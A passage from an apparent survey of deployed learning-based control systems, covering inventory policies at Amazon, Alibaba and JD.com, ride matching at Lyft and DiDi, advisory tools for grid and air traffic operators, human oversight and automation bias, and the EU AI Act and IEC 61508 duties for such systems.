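Madeka and colleagues trained their policy directly through the replay. Because the arithmetic that updates the stock is known, the program can calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the total reward and adjust the policy accordingly. On 19 weeks of unseen data, the learned policy earned 79% as much as an ideal policy computed with knowledge of the future. A newsvendor rule, which sets a target stock level by weighing lost sales against leftover goods, earned 65%, and an adjusted version earned 74%, so much of the improvement over the basic rule did not require learning.

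The live trial lasted 26 weeks and covered 10,000 products, which the researchers randomly assigned to the learned policy or Amazon's existing newsvendor system. Compared with the existing system, the learned policy reduced stock by about 12% (± 6 percentage points), with no detectable change in revenue.

*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three more trials, each lasting several months and covering thousands of products. The table shows the change from the existing rule. All percentages were statistically significant at the 95% level.

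| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | no clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | no clear change |
| Sales | no clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

In the first trial, the policy ordered much more, yet stock fell and sales did not clearly change. A likely explanation is that suppliers delivered only part of what the policy ordered. In the 2022 simulator, they always delivered in full. For the second and third trials, the researchers trained the policy with a different model of deliveries, which had closely reproduced the first trial's effect on stock.

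The second trial raised sales by holding more stock, so whether it succeeded depends on what the extra stock costs. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) describes this as a common difficulty at Amazon, where supply-chain experiments often improve one measure and worsen another. These experiments are also slow. A change in ordering takes weeks to affect revenue because the supplier has to send the goods and customers have to buy them.

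Randomly dividing products between the learned policy and the old rule can also bias the comparison when the products share a warehouse. If the learned policy fills the shelves with its half of the products, the old rule has less room for the other half and looks worse than it is. Alternating the two policies over time avoids this, but the effects of one policy can carry over into the next period and distort the comparison.

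### A price for warehouse space

A policy that considers one product at a time cannot tell whether the warehouse is full. Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, handle this by charging every product for the space it uses. The reward for product i in week t becomes

$$R_{i,t}-\lambda_t\,w_i\,I_{i,t},$$

where I is the stock left at the end of the week, w is the space each unit takes, and λ is the price of space. This price is a Lagrange multiplier that can change every week. Once the price is set, the policy can decide on each product separately.

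Suppose three products share the 100-unit warehouse. If space were free, the policy would hold 50 units of each, and it holds 10 fewer of each for every dollar added to the price of space. At $1.67 the total is 100 units, which just fits, but at $1 it is 120 and the warehouse overflows. The price therefore keeps stock within the limit only if it is set correctly, and it has to be set in advance because deliveries take weeks.

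The usual method, model predictive control, simulates the coming weeks and searches for prices that keep stock within the limit. This is difficult with a learned policy, which also uses page visits, costs and other data that model predictive control would have to simulate. Eisenach and colleagues instead trained a second network, the neural coordinator, to predict the prices directly. Its training penalises stock above the limit, unnecessarily high prices, and price forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

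Amazon has only one history of its warehouse capacity, so the researchers generated many artificial ones with sudden jumps, as happens when a building opens or closes. They then replayed a year of demand for 250,000 products against 100 of these histories. The table shows the results when each replay began with Amazon's actual stock. Rewards are relative to those of the existing rule without a space limit.

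| | Learned policy, no price | Learned policy, coordinator | Existing rule, no price | Existing rule, predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the limit | 31.4% | 2.4% | 26.5% | 5.3% |
| Weeks more than 10% over the limit | 42.2% | 10.7% | 38.7% | 17.6% |
| Reward | 102.1 | 100.7 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

The coordinator greatly reduced overflows at little expense, but stock was still more than 10% over the limit about one week in nine. The formal constraint applies only to expected stock, so it allows some overflow even when the prices are right. Many of the artificial limits were also so tight that a real company would have built more space.

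It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the coordinator, because the researchers did not test it with the existing rule or test predictive control with the learned policy. They also simplified the problem by giving every product the same size and placing no limit on deliveries. These results come only from replays. A live test could not simply divide products at random, because the price depends on the total stock of all products. *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness* (Liu, Liu and Eisenach, 2025) extends the price forecasts to products that the retailer can order with either of two delivery times.

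### Alibaba and JD.com

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites research in which deep reinforcement learning matched good rules on some classic inventory problems only after expensive tuning, and specialised rules often beat it. Tuning was an obstacle at Alibaba too, where one training run takes about a day. Xie and colleagues reduced the problem by building a familiar inventory rule into the policy. The network chooses a target level, and the program orders

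$$\max(0,\ \text{target}-\text{stock on hand and on the way}).$$

The network sets a target stock level and orders the difference between that target and the stock on hand or on the way. With 70 units in stock, none on the way and a target of 110, it orders 40. Ordering this way makes an untrained network less likely to keep ordering when the shelves are full. The network also sets the target as a weighted sum of recent and forecast demand, so one policy can handle products that sell 10 or 10,000 units a week. In a test on past data, after ten tuning runs, the same algorithm without these two changes had a share of out-of-stock days 10 percentage points higher and held stock about six days longer.

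This structure guides learning but does not limit the orders, because the network can still choose a target that is far too high. Alibaba also penalizes stockouts instead of capping them. In the test on past data, cutting the share of days out of stock by one percentage point counted about as much as cutting turnover time (the average time a unit spends in stock) by two days.

The evidence from live use comes from three comparisons:

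- **July 2024:** Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, their stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their turnover time by 9.5 days.
- **April 2025:** Alibaba extended the policy to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Turnover time was one day shorter for imports and two days shorter for domestic products than in a simulation of the old methods, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts.
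- **July and August 2025:** Turnover time for imports was 20% shorter than in the same months of 2024.

The first result probably overstates the benefit, because Alibaba chose products with serious inventory problems. Some of those products would have recovered anyway, and comparing them with the healthier 90% does not correct for this. The third comparison cannot separate the policy's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in a year. The second is the most informative about ordinary products, although it depends on the simulation of the old methods.

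Based on the second comparison, Alibaba estimates that it needs 350 million yuan less stock, out of about 5 billion. The annual saving is about 13.3 million yuan, the cost of financing that stock.

At JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, Zhao, Yu and colleagues' *ORPR* (2025) trains a network to imitate a solver's orders, then refines it with reinforcement learning. JD.com tested the policy throughout September 2025 on 331 snack products, covering 3,899 product-warehouse combinations. Compared with the existing algorithm, the policy cut turnover time by 5.3 days, raised the share of products in stock by 2.3%, and reduced the cost of holding stock by about 30%. These gains are larger than those from Alibaba's full rollout, but they come from one month and three categories of snack.

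### Matching drivers to riders

In ride-hailing, sending the nearest driver can be a mistake, because the ride also determines where that driver will be available next. Lyft therefore learns a value V for each place and time, which estimates how much a driver there will earn over the following hours. Every few seconds, it scores the possible matches between waiting riders and available drivers:

$$\text{score}=r+(1-p)\big(\gamma^{d}V(s')-V(s)\big).$$

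Here r is the expected fare, p the chance of a cancellation, d the length of the trip, s the driver's current position and s′ the destination.

Suppose a driver is downtown, where V is $30. One rider offers $20 for a trip to a suburb where V is $14, and another offers $15 for a trip to the airport, where V is $32. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the suburban trip scores 20 + 14 − 30 = 4 and the airport trip scores 15 + 32 − 30 = 17, so the airport trip is the better choice despite its lower fare.

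A solver then picks the set of matches with the highest total score, giving each driver at most one rider and each rider at most one driver. Bad values can lead to poor matches, but the solver still won't send one driver to two riders at once. This makes it easier to keep updating the values during live operation, which would be much riskier in a reactor. On New Year's Eve in Miami, for example, the values rose when drivers became scarce and returned to normal within days.

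Azagirre and colleagues still had trouble deploying the system. An early version left out some details of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. They also decided against using a deep network to estimate the values because it would have been too hard to inspect in such an important system.

DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, uses a similar method in some of its international cities. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that matches drivers and riders every two seconds and updates the values every ten. The system removes matches unlikely to end in a completed trip and adjusts the threshold based on recent results. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), also at DiDi, replace the separate prediction and matching stages with a single learned process in *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based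 Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching*. They report better results than competing methods on benchmarks built from DiDi's data.

### Alternating policies in time

Lyft tested its system by switching each entire region between the old and new methods. Dividing users into two groups would not have worked, because both groups would have shared the same drivers. In a simplified version of the design, a coin toss decides which method runs in the first hour, and the other method runs in the second. The order reverses the following week, so each method covers the same hours of the week.

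Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, because drivers reach better positions only by carrying riders there. The team concluded that each period had to be longer than four hours, which meant fewer periods per week and a longer experiment. The team also discarded data from just before and after each switch.

Under the new method, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Azagirre and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. Lyft's estimate of more than $30 million a year in extra revenue comes from its internal models, so it is less certain than the effects measured in the experiment.

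DiDi alternated its new method with a standard one every three hours for two weeks in five cities. The table shows the percentage change under the new method.

| City | Samples (millions) | Total driver income | Completion rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.5 | +1.98 | +0.26 | +0.09 |
| II | 6.1 | +1.26 | +0.68 | +0.53 |
| IV | 1.0 | +0.28 | +0.45 | +0.46 |
| V | 0.5 | −0.74 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
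| VI | 0.2 | +0.15 | −1.10 | −0.30 |
| Weighted average | | +1.34 | +0.42 | +0.30 |

Cities I and II supplied 86% of the samples, so the average is a poor guide to the smaller cities, where most measures got worse. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that a short-sighted method already works well where drivers and riders are sparse. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to tell whether the losses were real. If DiDi's cities took as long to settle as Lyft's, most of each three-hour period would also have been transition, which could have hidden part of the effect.

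The researchers call their simulator fairly realistic because it predicted the direction of the changes, but it was much less accurate about their size. In City I, it predicted a 7.1% rise in the acceptance rate, and the live rise was 0.09%. The live test used a more limited version and compared it with a different old method, so simulator error may not explain the whole gap.

After DiDi fully launched the system in one city in December 2021, a comparison with other areas put the improvement at up to 5.3%. This is about four times the average income gain in the alternating trial, but it comes from a single city where other things may also have changed.

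### Limits the systems enforce and limits they price

| Limit | Treatment in the published systems |
|---|---|
| One ride per driver at a time | The solver enforces it |
| Low chance of completing the trip (DiDi) | The program removes the match, with a threshold that adjusts |
| Long pickup distance (DiDi) | A penalty lowers the match's score |
| Warehouse space (Amazon) | A predicted price discourages excess stock |
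| Products out of stock (Alibaba) | A weight in the reward discourages stockouts |

A penalty can protect people much less in one place than in another. DiDi's researchers tuned the penalty for long pickups separately for two cities in simulation. At the start of the day, its weight was 0.002 in City I and 0.22 in City II, on a scale where the weights for the fare and the future value add up to 1. The penalty could hardly affect matches in City I, so riders there had almost no protection from long waits. A maximum pickup distance would protect riders equally in both cities, but some requests would go unanswered.

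Service levels have the same weakness. Alibaba's staff set goals for availability and turnover, and the software converts them into reward weights. The policy can then let a slow-selling product run out more often if this saves enough stock elsewhere. The average stockout rate may not change, but the product's supplier loses sales. To prevent this, the retailer would need a separate violation budget for each supplier or group of products.

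Lyft's score is meant to raise drivers' total earnings, but it also affects how work is shared among them. Because the formula subtracts the value of the driver's current position, V, it favours drivers waiting in places with poor prospects. If two drivers could serve the same rider equally well, and V is $10 for one and $30 for the other, the first driver's score is $20 higher. V depends on the place and time rather than the driver, so two drivers waiting on the same corner have the same V even if one has earned $200 that day and the other $20.

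Both published formulas also omit hours worked, so they don't distinguish a driver in the eleventh hour of a shift from one who has just started. A platform can enforce an hours limit in other software, for example by logging drivers out, but a driver may reach the limit in the middle of a long trip. The matching program could prevent this with a mask. If a driver has 30 minutes left and a trip would take 40, the mask would remove that match before the solver runs. Fair pay is harder to enforce this way because it depends on earnings over days or weeks, so the program would have to keep a running total for each driver.

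## Human operators and legal duties in critical infrastructure

People still make the decisions in grid control rooms and air traffic control centres, and most agents for these settings are designed to advise them. Lyft's software, by contrast, pairs drivers with riders without anybody approving each match. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation automates an air traffic controller's decisions. Existing tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but they don't suggest what to do. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that grid engineers also search for most remedies by hand, relying on experience and simulation software.

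One reason for the caution is that the effects of a bad decision can spread. For example, when an overloaded power line disconnects, its power can overload the next one. Operators are also responsible for the result, and they may know things that are missing from the software's data. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has put an advisory tool called GridOptions into its control room. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that the tool should remain advisory until it has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

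### What a recommendation should contain

An instruction such as "split substation 12" leaves the operator only the choice of accepting or rejecting it. To judge it, the operator needs to know its predicted effect, how uncertain that prediction is, and what the alternatives are. Suppose a forecast shows a line exceeding its capacity at 18:00, and a tool offers two remedies:

| | Do nothing | Plan A | Plan B |
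|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted peak loading | 108% | 97% | 88% |
| Likely range | 99–117% | 90–105% | 82–95% |
| Switching operations | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Latest time to start | – | 17:40 | 17:10 |

Both plans work if the forecast is right. If it is wrong, the ranges show that plan A could leave the line overloaded, but plan B needs three times as many switching operations. The last row gives what Mussi and colleagues call the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. An operator who prefers plan A can wait until 17:10 for a better forecast and still have time for plan B.

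GridOptions is an optimiser that offers operators several plans for the next 24 hours, with different trade-offs between the security of the grid and the complexity of the plan. It does not use reinforcement learning, but advice from a learned policy would need to include the same information. According to the 2024 paper *GridOptions Tool*, the tool's plans were significantly better than the strategies operators already knew. The tool still lacked an estimate of its own uncertainty when Leyli-abadi and colleagues reviewed it.

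The best form of advice also depends on the time available. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. Close to real time, forecasts are accurate but operators have little time to act. A day ahead, they have more time but the forecasts are less accurate. The researchers therefore propose a single fast plan for emergencies, a set of staggered plans for later the same day, and separate groups of plans for different weather forecasts a day ahead. They have not yet tested these designs in use.

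### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is an EU research project on how such advice might develop into shared or automatic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million, according to Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*. Grid operators, railways and an air traffic organisation work on it with universities and research institutes. The project distinguishes three levels of control:

- **Full human control:** The software gathers information and may suggest actions, but a person carries out every action.
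- **Co-learning:** The person and the software can both make decisions and act, so each needs to know what the other is doing. The software learns from the operator's feedback, and the operator learns how the software behaves.
- **Full AI-based control:** The software performs simple, clearly defined functions by itself, and the operator decides how to combine them. If something fails, the operator takes back more detailed control.

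The third level may demand the most of the operator, who has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

The project tests its methods in Grid2Op, Flatland and the air traffic simulator BlueSky. *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, a page in the EU's CORDIS research database, lists six use cases across the three industries, including relieving overloaded power lines, rescheduling trains after a disruption, and dividing airspace into sectors that controllers can manage.

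The evaluation protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* describes separate programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and indicators that include how well the system recovers. Other measures cover the operators' workload, trust and experience of using the software. The protocol therefore covers much more than the survival time that Grid2Op studies usually report.

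So many indicators also make it easier to find a favourable result. Comparing two equally good assistants on 62 independent indicators at the usual 5% significance level will show about three differences by chance. Before the test, an operator would need to choose the few indicators that matter most and treat some of them as limits that must be met, however good the other results are.

AI4REALNET is also developing software that predicts when an agent is about to fail. Such a warning is useful only if it arrives while there is still time to decide. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns. As of May 2026, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* listed that document among the project's public results, but no results from either campaign.

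### Trials with operators and instructors

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial with working operators. It tested GridOptions with all eight of the tool's users, senior operators at TenneT, who each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four completed them without difficulty, two asked about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. Scores averaged 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust.

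Three operators then used the tool freely and rated it 92 for usability and 0 for workload. The researchers had chosen two of them because they did best in the first round. The workload score of 0 suggests that the test did not resemble a stressful shift. Task success measured whether operators could use the screens, not whether they made better decisions with the tool. The trial included no poor advice, so it could not show whether operators would notice it.

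Carvell and colleagues ran two simulated air traffic control agents through three 30-minute exercises each, and instructors in the UK graded them by the standards of a basic course for trainee controllers. One agent, Hawk, followed rules based on interviews with experts, and the other, Falcon, was an optimiser. Neither used reinforcement learning. In January 2025, Falcon passed only in coordination with neighbouring sectors, and Hawk failed in every category. After revisions, Hawk passed in controlling, planning and coordination that August, but still failed on safety.

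Yet the assessors commented that both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart, so a benchmark that counted only losses of separation would have recorded no violations. The instructors applied a stricter test, whether the aircraft would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. To pass, a controller might stop one aircraft's climb 1,000 feet below another's path instead of relying on a later turn. This resembles the recoverable states used in predictive shielding, with no further instructions as the fallback. Hawk failed the test six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

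At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded exercises. Their grades were reasonably consistent, with an agreement of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were as consistent for agents as for human trainees. The agents worked alone in the trial, so it does not show how well a controller would work with one.

### Does a person in the loop make the system safe?

Suppose an assistant gives bad advice once in 100 cases and the operator catches nine out of ten mistakes, so a bad action reaches the grid once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose engineers improve the assistant until it is wrong only once in 1,000 cases. Because the operator rarely sees a mistake, they check less carefully and catch only four out of ten. Bad actions then reach the grid in 0.6 of every 1,000 cases, which is only 40% fewer than before, although the assistant makes 90% fewer mistakes.

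The operator's check is also weaker if it relies on the same information as the assistant. A faulty sensor can mislead both the assistant and the operator reading the control-room screen in the same way.

Some grid emergencies are over too quickly for anyone to approve a response. Even when there are several minutes, the operator may need most of them to telephone a substation and arrange the switching. Preparing plans the day before helps with foreseeable problems. For faster emergencies, staff can approve in advance the conditions under which the software may act, but they then supervise a rule instead of each decision.

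Operators can rely too much on automated advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to warn of an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people without it. Some also followed the aid's advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Mussi and colleagues warn that an operator who trusts an assistant too much in a grid emergency might neglect a manual action that would prevent a wider blackout.

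Viebahn and colleagues argue that showing the evidence for and against several plans reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust. That is plausible, but their trial did not test it. A direct test would include some deliberately bad recommendations in simulator exercises and count how many good and bad ones the operators reject. Both counts are needed because an operator who rejects every recommendation would catch all the bad ones without benefiting from the tool.

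**Loss of skill.** *Being in Control*, a study based on interviews and questionnaires, finds that less steady supply currently gives grid operators more active work, but that automation is expected to make their work more passive. This would cause difficulty when the automation fails. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Grid operators' work consists largely of such mental tasks.

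Regular practice without the assistant is the obvious remedy. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) points to a way to measure whether it works, by testing what people have learned at the end of each task as well as their performance. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, which would give them practice during ordinary work.

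**Unfamiliar strategies.** An assistant is most useful when it finds plans that staff would have missed, but those plans are also the hardest to check. Falcon's routes, for example, were less like the techniques taught to controllers than Hawk's. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose an alert whenever a tool recommends an action it has not recommended before. Operators could then study unusual plans in quiet periods, and the tool could offer only familiar ones in an emergency. This restriction would reduce performance somewhat, but operators could check the plans in time.

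Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators generally saw automation as essential but had concerns about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, partly because of past experience with too many tools and outdated systems. The sample is too small for precise percentages. If 9 of 15 randomly chosen operators held an opinion, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all operators would be 32% to 84%.

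Mussi and colleagues conclude that it remains an open question how far human oversight is feasible, even as the law increasingly requires it.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk systems, in Annex III, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

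For critical infrastructure, the Act's recitals narrow this to components that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the system to function, such as software that monitors water pressure. A shield that prevents overloaded power lines fits this description well. An agent that schedules generators to save fuel is harder to classify, because its failure could endanger people but its purpose is ordinary operation. A data-centre cooling agent is hard to classify for the same reason. An agent that orders stock for an ordinary warehouse is not on the Act's list.

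A system that only gives advice is not automatically exempt. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work and do not materially influence a decision. A tool that ranks remedies for an overloaded line is unlikely to qualify, since its purpose is to influence the decision. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the draft guidelines on classification that the European Commission has published.

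Railways and aviation are not listed in that part of Annex III. They remain mainly under their own safety laws, which the Act amended so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules for AI safety components. An agent that reschedules trains is therefore not automatically subject to the same duties as one that reroutes electricity, even if both do similar work.

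### What the duties are

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, has most of the duties. A grid operator that builds a tool for its own control room can be both provider and user. The provider must:

- identify risks and reduce them throughout the system's life;
- use suitable training and test data;
- keep technical documentation and have the system record events automatically;
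- give users instructions, including the system's known limits;
- design the system so that people can oversee it;
- achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

For critical infrastructure, the provider normally checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. The organisation using the system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene.

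The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be made aware that people tend to rely on it too much. These rules give operators the means to oversee the system, but a provider could meet them without measuring how often operators catch bad advice. Stopping the system can also be unsafe. In the microgrid example, it would leave the village without power.

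Retraining also requires a new compliance assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so a company that retrains its agent daily, as the BCOOLER team did, would need to define in advance what retraining may change and how it will check each new version.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, including those for critical infrastructure. For AI safety components in products covered by EU product-safety laws, they begin on 2 August 2028. Railways and aviation will not come directly under the full list of duties on the later date, because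 their own laws still govern how the requirements apply.

The Commission had proposed linking the delay to the readiness of technical standards and other support, but the final law has fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). From August 2028, the amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Act generally exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. An operator that installs an agent before December 2027 may therefore avoid the duties for some time.

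In the US, the reliability standard PER-003 requires grid operators to staff their real-time control posts with people certified by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Certification covers their knowledge, but not how well they work with a particular AI assistant.

### Functional safety and components that learn

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, long predates the AI Act and has four levels of reliability. At the lowest level, a safety function that operates continuously must have a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, showing this from operation alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years.

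The standard therefore relies heavily on how engineers design and check the system. They write down each requirement, trace it to the part of the program that carries it out, and test that part. A neural network has no separate part for "never overload this line", so engineers cannot produce much of this evidence. IEC 61508 also requires engineers to analyse the impact of any change to safety software before making it. An agent that retrains every night would need a new analysis each time, unless it works outside the safety function.

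ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers how AI can fit into this system. It classifies AI by whether existing safety standards can assess it or additional measures are needed, and by whether it performs the safety function or only affects it indirectly. The simplest arrangement for a learned policy is to leave the safety function to conventional equipment. On a power grid, for example, a protective relay can disconnect an overloaded line whatever the policy recommends.

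This separation works only if the policy does not trigger the protection too often. Suppose the protection fails once in 1,000 times it is needed. If the existing controller triggers it once a year, a dangerous failure happens about once in 1,000 years. If a new agent triggers it every week, that happens about once in 19 years. Engineers therefore need to count how often an agent triggers the protection during its trial, even if the protection works every time.
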